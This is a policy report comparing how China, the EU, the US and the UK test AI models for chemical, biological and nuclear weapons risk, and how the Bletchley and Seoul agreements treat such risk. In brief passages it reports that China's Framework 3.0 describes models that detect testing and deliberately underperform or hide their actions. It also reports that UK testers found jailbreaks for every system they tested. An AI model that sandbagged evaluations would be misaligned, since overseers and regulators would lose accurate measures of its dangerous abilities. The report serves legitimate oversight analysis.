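Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework came out on 15 September 2025, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Sheehan and Singer report that it warned of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". Extremists and terrorists might get this knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while answering. Sheehan and Singer think this may be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern model inevitably involves dual-use knowledge.

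The framework again recommended excluding sensitive data from training, but this does not solve the problem it had just described. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models can still use dangerous text in a prompt. A model that retrieves documents can find that text itself.

Version 2.0 also warned that open-source models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". It proposed only to better assess how flaws spread from one model to another, a remedy Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying. Version 2.0 introduced a system for grading risks by a model's level of intelligence, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Ten days later, TC260 invited organisations to help turn the grading system into a formal standard.

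TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026, having drafted it with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework's opening principles call for active study of consensus norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. Foreign governments could respond to this call, but it does not specify which risks are catastrophic or how to measure them.

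The new version is more specific about why models are hard to control. It says that users can remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards on open-source models, that developers cannot repair every copy, and that outsiders struggle to audit the safeguards on closed models.

Version 3.0 also describes models that notice they are being tested and deliberately perform worse or hide what they have done. A low score on a weapons test might therefore mean that the model hid its abilities, and two governments would also need to rule this out before accepting each other's results.

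In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described how officials want assessments to work: companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results, and regulators would carry out spot checks. This would be more independent than Anthropic's system if the third parties were free to disagree. But Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, said China still lacked regular professional testing of safety guardrails. This is a notable gap because China's compulsory test consists largely of checking those guardrails.

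### Yellow and red lines

The closest Chinese equivalent to Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds is in the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, published it in July 2025. The framework sets two thresholds for each of seven kinds of risk, including biological and chemical risks.

A yellow line is an early warning. A model that crosses it needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. A red line marks an unacceptable risk, and crossing it means suspending development, release or both. Models below the yellow line are in the green zone, and developers can release them normally, with continued monitoring.

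The laboratory tested 18 models that month, including Chinese and American ones. None crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion. In biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone. It said it would need detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment to reach a firmer conclusion.

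Two months earlier, Anthropic had turned on extra safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because of similar doubt. Under the Shanghai framework, doubt about most of 18 models did not lead to extra safeguards, because the laboratory did not control the models and their developers had not agreed to follow its rules. Some were open-weight models already in circulation, so it was too late for a controlled release.

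The result is still encouraging for an agreement. Researchers in Shanghai and San Francisco independently set an early-warning level and a higher level, and found the same uncertainty about the first. They would have more trouble agreeing on the second, because the Shanghai red line calls for a halt, whereas Anthropic's framework allows a model above a threshold to be released if its safeguards are strong enough.

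China's counterpart to AISI and CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and has no legal power to test a model before release. In 2025, Geopolitechs expected a new China-led international organisation to replace it as the country's main body for AI safety governance. British and American testers could compare methods with CnAISDA's members, but any requirement to test would have to come from the CAC.

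### The draft export ban

In October 2026, China proposed rules that could stop some AI models from leaving the country. The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology want to add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to their list of banned and restricted exports. JT&N's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a Chinese law firm's analysis, counts six AI technologies that the draft would ban and 17 that would need a licence. Companies have had to register exports of all of them since 16 October, but the bans and licences were still proposals when the firm published its analysis in mid-November.

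In answers reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the ministry said it wants to ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious code because terrorists or other non-state actors could use it as a weapon in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, defence or government systems.

The draft would also ban exports of certain technologies for working with disease-causing microbes. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* lists these among five biomedical additions. The ministry says the ban protects human health and national biosecurity. Restricting laboratory technology may well be useful, since the novices in the 2025 trial struggled with practical work, but it does not control what people can learn about microbes from a language model.

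A separate rule on training data might cover some biological models. The draft would ban exports of models trained on China's "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", which The Straits Times describes as information that could endanger national security or public safety if it leaked. Unpublished data on dangerous pathogens could qualify. But JT&N notes that important data does not count if anyone can legally obtain it in public. The rule would therefore not cover a model that learned virology from published papers, even if it had learned enough to help an attacker.

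The other restrictions on large models depend mainly on size and rank. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a licence would be necessary to export the core technology of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (individual calculations) to train it;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
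- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, safety or use.

ChinaTalk found no released Chinese model above the first limit, and put the largest at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the way there. Four models released since mid-2024, including Kimi K3, were above the second. The difference comes from a design called mixture of experts, in which a model uses only a small part of itself for each token. A common estimate of training computation is:

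C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A model with two trillion parameters that uses 50 billion for each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens would have a C of about 9 × 10²⁴. That is less than a tenth of the first limit, although the model is large enough to meet the second.

None of the three conditions measures how dangerous a model is. A small model with unusual skill in virology could be exported without a licence if it stayed out of the rankings, while a huge model that was useless to an attacker would need one. A developer could also avoid the size condition by keeping a model just under two trillion parameters. In 2024, TC260 suggested registering powerful systems above a threshold. The Commerce Ministry has now set numbers for a threshold, but it applies to exports, not safety tests.

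### What the draft would mean for open weights abroad

The ministry would treat the same restricted model differently depending on how it left China.

| Route abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Foreigners use it through an app, website or programming interface | Not covered |
| The developer publishes the weights | Covered, but with automatic licensing |
| The developer runs it on its own cloud servers abroad | Covered, with automatic licensing available |
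| The developer installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Covered, and may need a full licence |
| The technology is already public | Not covered |

The ministry says it would approve open-source exports almost as soon as companies reported them. If it keeps that promise, most Chinese open-weight models will remain available abroad. The government would still gain a record of upcoming releases and a procedure it could tighten later. Technology on the banned list would not qualify for a licence.

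These distinctions are almost the opposite of what weapons risk would call for, because a model that anonymous strangers can download and modify gets an automatic licence, while one on a known customer's servers may need a full licence. The rules make more sense if the ministry mainly wants to keep valuable technology from foreign competitors and preserve the goodwill that open releases have earned.

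The draft also gives developers a reason to release models early. ChinaTalk points out that the rules exclude technology already in the public domain, so a company could publish a large model before they became final. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) gives 15 November as the end of the public consultation. A safety rule that exempted everything released before a deadline would create the same incentive.

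Three months before the draft, Xi Jinping endorsed "open source and openness" in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Some newspapers took this as support for open-weight models, and two days after the speech Alibaba announced that its Qwen-3.8 model would be open. ASPI analyst Alex Colville cautions that the phrase is a slogan dating from 2017 that refers broadly to sharing research and technology, and that Xi did not promise that the most advanced models would stay open.

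Events since then support Colville. Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg in November that Alibaba had released its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing its weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot had cut their models' hacking abilities. They link these changes to the draft export ban. This is plausible, but Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro a week after the draft came out, so it must have chosen the training data before the draft appeared. The ministry says it consulted major companies beforehand, so Moonshot may have known about the ban in advance, or it may have had its own reasons for the cuts.

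Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, told an audience in Hong Kong that the cyber ability of models, "and soon the bio ability", would become strong enough to do real harm.

### Two readings of the same rules

China may be building a release test comparable to those in the West. Chinese guidance has named biological and chemical weapons since 2024, a state-backed laboratory has tested models for the risk, and officials want outside verification as well as self-assessment. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. As a precedent, TC260's work on labelling AI-generated content went from a plan to standards in force within months. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, says in CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ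 in how they frame and rank them.

The other reading is that China is building political and strategic control and calling it safety. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a single document can use it for pandemics, dissent and trade disputes. Version 3.0 of the framework lists foreign export controls as a safety risk inherent to AI. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary in OhmyNews, notes that the framework also includes threats to national ideology and "cognitive warfare". According to Thorbecke's *AI armageddon looks different from China*, when China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote about AI in September 2026, his main concern was social stability.

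The export list fits this second reading better than the first. ChinaTalk sees the list's controls on frontier models as primarily a way to protect intellectual property, and other controls on the list cover tools for China's minority languages. Charles Li, an analyst at the security research company TeamT5, told Bloomberg that Beijing increasingly regards its models' hacking abilities as strategic assets. Mixed motives are not unique to China. Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reports that in June the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a restriction it later lifted.

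The second reading describes current law more accurately, because no binding Chinese rule requires a developer to measure whether a model can help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. The first reading describes what some Chinese researchers and officials are trying to add, and political control may have made their job easier. The CAC already has a filing system, standard question banks and the power to keep a chatbot off the market, so it could add weapons questions quickly. Testing whether a model can help build a weapon would be a bigger change, because it requires specialists, versions of the model without refusals and, at the most demanding level, laboratory trials.

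Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that China has begun drafting a compulsory national safety standard for AI agents, which Tse says would be the first in the world. If the standard makes developers measure what an agent can do, regulators could apply the same approach to biology. A standard that mainly lists things an agent must refuse would extend the existing filing test to agents.

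## Release rules and government testing in the EU, the US and the UK

Like China, the Western governments do not require a model to pass a test for weapons risks before release. The European Union comes closest, because its law requires developers of the most powerful models to assess these risks and lets regulators intervene if the assessment is poor. In the United States, a few states make the largest developers publish their safety plans, while the federal government tests models only by agreement with developers. Britain has an experienced testing body, but it cannot stop a release.

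### Which models the EU law covers

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The law firm Latham & Watkins describes this as risk specific to highly capable models, which have a significant impact because of their reach or foreseeable harm to public health, security and other interests.

Nobody can apply that definition to a model before training it, so the Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) noted that this threshold covered every frontier model at the time. The developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold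 if its impact or capabilities are equivalent.

The EU threshold is low enough to cover some Chinese models. ChinaTalk estimates that the largest of them used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in training, which is twice the EU threshold but a fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold in American laws.

Computing power is still a crude guide to danger. Take a mixture-of-experts model that uses 50 billion parameters for each token. By the usual estimate, C ≈ 6 × N × D, it reaches the European line when

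D = 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 5 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 33 trillion tokens.

The presumption applies if the developer trains the model on 34 trillion tokens but not if it stops at 32 trillion, although the two versions would contain about the same knowledge of virology. The Commission could correct for this by using its power to designate smaller models, but it would first need evidence that a model is unusually capable, and a developer below the threshold has no duty to produce that evidence.

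### What the Code of Practice asks a developer to do

The Act requires developers, in general terms, to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the details in its Safety and Security chapter, which independent experts drafted. On artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who led the drafting call the Code a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. Companies that don't sign it must show compliance in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

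For CBRN weapons, a signatory works through these steps:

1. **Identify the risk.** The Code names CBRN as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. It covers models that make an attack much easier to attempt and those that make one much more damaging.
2. **Test the model.** Testers have to match the elicitation that a realistic attacker could manage, and guard against a model that deliberately underperforms.
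3. **Estimate the harm.** The developer describes how an attack might unfold and estimates how likely and how severe it would be.
4. **Compare the result with acceptance criteria.** The developer must have defined measurable risk tiers in advance, including at least one that the model has not reached, and must allow a safety margin for uncertainty.
5. **Add safeguards and decide.** If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must reduce it or hold the model back.
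6. **Report.** The law firm BCLP says signatories must send a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, before placing a model on the market.

The first step is broader than any of the company thresholds described earlier. It includes radiological and nuclear weapons, which Anthropic's current thresholds leave out, and a model could qualify by helping experts without replacing them.

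In the fourth step, the developer sets the threshold for passing. Suppose one company decides that an uplift ratio above 2 is unacceptable and another sets the limit at 5. A model with a ratio of 2.53, the figure Anthropic measured for Claude Opus 4, would fail at the first company and pass at the second. Both could comply with the Code if they justified their choices well enough. METR's (2025) template for company safety frameworks, drawn mainly from the Code, combines example wording with placeholders for the developer to fill in.

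European law requires each developer to set and justify its own safety threshold, rather than setting one for all developers. The AI Office can criticise the reasoning in the Model Report, but the developer can release the model without the Office's approval.

The Code normally requires signatories to let qualified independent evaluators test a model. They can skip this if they can't find any, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already been through the whole process. The second exception is a form of the marginal-risk argument, with tighter conditions than OpenAI's version for gpt-oss. The new model can score at most negligibly higher on simple benchmarks, and the developer must know enough about the older model to make the comparison. Small allowances can still add up over many releases, so the Commission would have to watch how often developers use the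 exception.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the chapter may indicate the norms that shape global expectations for frontier AI. That seems plausible for the procedure, since the Shanghai framework has similar steps, but it is less likely for the pass line, because Europe has none for others to copy.

### Open-weight models in Europe

The AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some of its duties, unless they pose systemic risk. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* made this explicit by applying its safety section to every model with systemic risk. A Chinese company that offers a large enough open-weight model in the EU therefore has the same duties as an American company that offers a hosted one.

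The final Code makes those duties harder to meet with open weights. Safeguards must suit how the developer releases the model and withstand attacks such as further training. Refusals alone would not meet that requirement, so an honest assessment would have to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability even after such training, as OpenAI tried to do for gpt-oss.

The original developer also carries the responsibility more or less alone. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. Someone who makes a model dangerous this way may be committing a crime, but the AI Act would not require them to assess the modified model.

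### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties on developers began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. A panel of scientists can alert the Commission to a suspected systemic risk. If the Commission finds a serious problem, it can require safeguards, restrict the model's availability, or order the developer to withdraw or recall it. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

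The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million.

These powers suit hosted models. A recall order for an open-weight model would remove the official download page but none of the existing copies. Recall is Europe's strongest power, but it is least effective on open-weight models, which most need testing before release.

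The Commission could still create something like a common pass line through its decisions. If it told one company that a ratio of 5 was too lenient, other companies would hesitate to propose the same ratio. This would take years, and would help other governments only if the Commission published its reasons.

### California and New York

American states have acted before Congress. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and assess models against them. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a summary of the assessment and describe any outside involvement in it.

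The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One way a model could contribute is by giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack would probably have met the casualty threshold because of the number of people it seriously injured.

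California's definition also handles the baseline problem well. It excludes information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. Developers are therefore not penalised when a model repeats what is in a textbook, but they can't excuse its output by pointing to a rival's chatbot, which would let the baseline drift with each new model.

The reporting duty is less useful against weapons misuse. Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But such misuse generally counts as an incident only once a catastrophic risk has caused harm. The five biology cases that Anthropic reported in September would probably not have qualified, because it stopped the users and no attack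 followed. A government that wants early warning of a weapons project would need companies to report such cases.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The ban would have been the nearest American equivalent to a binding release test. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill only with amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's, including its threshold of 50 people. New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and created an office to oversee developers.

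California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These are small sums for these companies. Both states can fine a company for failing to publish or follow a framework or make required reports, but not for setting too lenient a standard for its models to pass.

### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. It requires officials to develop a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and secures sensitive government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access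 to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a compulsory licence or approval. It does not mention biology, chemistry or nuclear weapons. It would not cover a model that was exceptional at virology but mediocre at hacking. Even if the government extended the order to biology, 30 days would be too short for a laboratory trial.

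Assessments under the order might come to cover biology indirectly. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that they may build on the work of CAISI, whose voluntary agreements with developers cover biosecurity and chemical weapons as well as cybersecurity. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed such agreements in May, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, and has no authority over releases.

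The public cannot tell how much of this work the order has incorporated. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the administration had completed the testing framework in August but did not describe its contents. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

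In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), the policy researcher Michelle De Mooy accepts that governments may need to review powerful models before release but objects to the secrecy. She points out that the government has long published the technical limits that trigger an export review, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods classified. It could do the same for AI. Publishing the limits would matter even more to a rival state such as China, which cannot match an American threshold it has never seen.

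Her account also shows that the government can interrupt a release even under a voluntary system. In the summer, an export-control order shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for 19 days, and OpenAI restricted access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks. Developers have no published test to prepare for and no clear way to appeal. De Mooy proposes a fixed time limit, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power.

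She also reports that, soon after the order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. CAISI still published reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July. If Washington published only its findings about Chinese models, Beijing could reasonably suspect that the tests were meant to embarrass competitors.

In September, the leaders of six technology companies signed a one-page accord with Trump. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the accord calls for internal controls covering biosecurity and chemical threats, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. It has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standard they apply. Eastland, in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, says the accord has no legal weight but marks a change for an administration that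 had distrusted outside evaluators.

### CAISI's chemistry benchmark

FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a new test that CAISI developed with Scale AI. It consists of 600 chemistry questions, written by specialists, that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. The centre released results in October, soon after the government renamed it CAISSI, replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence". About 30 models typically got half the questions right, and the best scored around 67%.

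The researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk of answering was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. A regulator judging chemical safety by refusal rates would therefore learn little about whether a model refuses the right questions.

DualChem begins to fill the gap in chemical testing. Scale says the test is meant to study how much a novice gains from a model, but the scores reported so far measure only the models' own accuracy. The questions are private, so a foreign laboratory could not repeat the test.

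### The federal bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists its requirements, including model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. The act would apply from 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as the state laws. Unlike those laws, it would require outside checks, but auditors would still need a standard to check against.

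The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action by early September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte was then hoping for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December.

The main dispute is over state laws. The original text would bar states from imposing new duties in the areas it covers, and Trahan's office said it would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that would keep stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not accepted the changes and that Trahan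 might go ahead without him.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Democrats will control both chambers in the next one, but with 56 of the 100 senators they will usually need Republican votes to reach the 60 required to end debate. The president has also "bristled at anything that could hinder the industry", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A federal release test with legal force looks unlikely soon.

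### What Britain's AI Security Institute tests

The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023. By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models in areas including chemistry and biology. It tests models with written questions and practical troubleshooting tasks, studies how much they help novices, and attacks their safeguards to see how long they last.

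The report found that models had overtaken specialists with doctorates on some of the written tests. Novices with a model were also nearly five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a workable protocol for producing a virus. This effect is much larger than the one Hong and colleagues found when novices had to do the laboratory work, though the two studies used different people and tasks.

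AISI found ways around the biological safeguards of every system it tested, but the effort required increased. Its experts took about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak (a method that works across many harmful requests) for one model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Hours of expert effort are a more useful measure than a refusal rate because they indicate what kind of attacker the safeguard would stop. Two governments could agree on a minimum number of hours, provided their testers were equally skilled.

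EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reported in October that AISI had found models better at answering biology questions but still struggling to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish. That difficulty resembles the planning failures in the 2025 laboratory trial. The same month, Ken McCallum, head of the domestic intelligence agency MI5, warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons.

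The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) can test hosted models because their developers give it access. It says companies "continue to work with us" because its tests are rigorous and reproducible. That is a fair reason to cooperate, but AISI has to preserve the relationship to keep its access. Until the Trends Report, it had shared its results mainly within government and with the companies. AISI can warn a developer or a minister about a dangerous model, but it cannot block the release.

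The Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but the government had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. It has funded testing instead. According to Hindustan Times, the new AI Biosecurity Lab is part of a £165 million national programme and will work with Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab aims to prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon and to speed up medical research. OpenAI and Anthropic may contribute up to twice the government's share, so ministers will need to keep that support separate from decisions about the companies' models. Otherwise a rival government would have an easy reason to dismiss the results.

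### Nuclear tests with the agencies that hold the secrets

American law treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone creates it, unless the government has declassified it. A company therefore cannot simply hire nuclear specialists to write a test, as it can in biology, because a good set of questions and correct answers could include material the company has no right to possess.

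Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration avoided this problem by having government specialists question Claude and pass back only a less sensitive list of warning signs, on which the company based its filter. The agency couldn't share classified examples, and Anthropic did not want to give the government its users' conversations, so they tested the filter on artificial prompts. A small artificial test is weak evidence about false alarms in ordinary use. If a filter makes no mistakes on n harmless examples, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. With 300 examples, that is 1%, or 10,000 wrongly flagged conversations in every million harmless ones.

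Filters don't help with an open-weight model, so the useful part of the process is the questioning by government specialists. They could give the developer a simple verdict before release without explaining it.

Other governments would need their own specialists. Britain has a nuclear weapons programme and could run such tests itself. The EU's Code requires developers to assess nuclear risk, but the Commission has no weapons scientists, and France is the only EU member with nuclear weapons. The Commission would have to ask the French government for help or accept American findings it could not check. The United States and China would have the same difficulty checking each other's findings.

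### The three systems compared

The American column has two parts because the states and the federal government have different rules.

| | EU | US: California and New York | US: federal government | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | All CBRN weapons, among other systemic risks | All CBRN weapons, among other catastrophic risks | Executive order covers cyber only; CAISI also tests biology and chemistry | AISI tests biology and chemistry, among other areas |
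| **Trigger** | Training above 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | Training above 10²⁶ operations; main duties also require revenue above $500 million | NSA decision based on a classified cyber benchmark; CAISI tests by agreement | Developer's agreement, except for open-weight models |
| **Tester** | Developer, usually with outside evaluators; the Commission can also test | Developer | NSA-led group and CAISI | AISI |
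| **Pass line** | Developer sets and justifies it | Developer sets and publishes its thresholds | None for CBRN weapons | None |
| **Penalty** | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Up to $1 million per violation in California; up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York | None under the order or CAISI's agreements | None |

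## The Bletchley and Seoul agreements

China, the European Union, the United States and Britain all leave open how much help with weapons a model may give before it must be kept off the market. In May 2024, 27 countries and the EU, but not China, said they would try to settle that question together and hoped to have proposals by February 2025. The effort never set a numerical limit.

### What governments signed in 2023 and 2024

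Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including China, the United States and Britain, endorsed the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They said they were "especially concerned" about risks in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology, and accepted that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or accidental. The declaration does not mention weapons. Governments also agreed to work on evaluation metrics and safety tests, but as part of their own policies, which "may differ based on national circumstances", so any of them could sign without changing a law.

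Ministers were more specific six months later. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they recognised that a model could pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris.

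This wording covers only non-state actors, which makes it easier for rivals to accept. It concerns what a model can do before anyone adds safeguards. But it leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons and does not define "meaningfully".

The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that countries had agreed "for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers used more cautious wording in their own text, where they "plan to collaborate" with companies and researchers, have the "ambition" of developing proposals, and do not name anyone to draft them.

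Brazil, China and Ireland had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but did not sign in Seoul, while Mexico and New Zealand signed for the first time. China, whose companies now lead in open-weight models, did not join the agreement that came closest to a weapons threshold. Ministers promised to promote outside evaluations only of models developed in their own jurisdictions, so the promise did not cover Chinese models.

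### Thresholds the companies promised to set

Sixteen companies made a firmer promise at the same summit. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks become "intolerable". A company that could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

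The companies also agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model had breached a threshold. Together, these promises came close to a release test. But each company would set its own thresholds, with advice from its home government where appropriate. Anthropic would consult the US government and Zhipu (now Z.ai) would consult the Chinese government, and nobody was responsible for reconciling their thresholds.

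Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to 20. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All 12 were among the 17 signatories based outside China. Six companies had published nothing, including all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices, but METR counts neither. Zhipu still had no framework for GLM-5.2 in June 2026.

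Twelve is also the most generous count, because a company can publish a framework without naming a weapons threshold that outsiders could check. Even a detailed threshold, such as Anthropic's CB-2, leaves a lot of room for judgement. The commitments still made such frameworks normal for large developers, and European and Californian law now requires something similar.

MiniMax joined very late. MLex (2025) reported that a revised British list, published three days before the Paris summit, included more Chinese companies than before. Chinese developers already had their own agreement by then.

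### The Chinese companies' version

In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. Singer (2025) compares them with the Seoul text in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* and finds some identical language. The companies promised to red-team for severe threats, to be open about what their models can and cannot do, and to organise themselves to keep their systems secure. They went further than the Seoul signatories on protecting data and infrastructure, and added a line on safety measures for open-source projects.

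The main difference is that the Seoul commitments, as Singer describes them, are fundamentally about red lines and what a company does when it reaches one. The Chinese commitments are not, so a company could keep all of them and still release a model it had found to be dangerous. Singer suggests that Beijing wanted to show support for AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, and that red lines may have looked too restrictive.

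The Chinese document may still have more influence in China than a voluntary pledge would in the West. A think tank under China's industry ministry announced it, and an industry alliance guided by the same ministry led the work. That alliance's recommendations in 2019 and 2020 formed the basis of later Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Singer also thinks China tends to launch a domestic version of an idea before joining the international one. For example, it announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before endorsing the Bletchley Declaration. He hoped many more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments in Paris, but only MiniMax and 01.AI did.

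### A red line from scientists

In March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit, senior Chinese and Western scientists agreed on a red line for weapons at a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). They declared that no AI system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.

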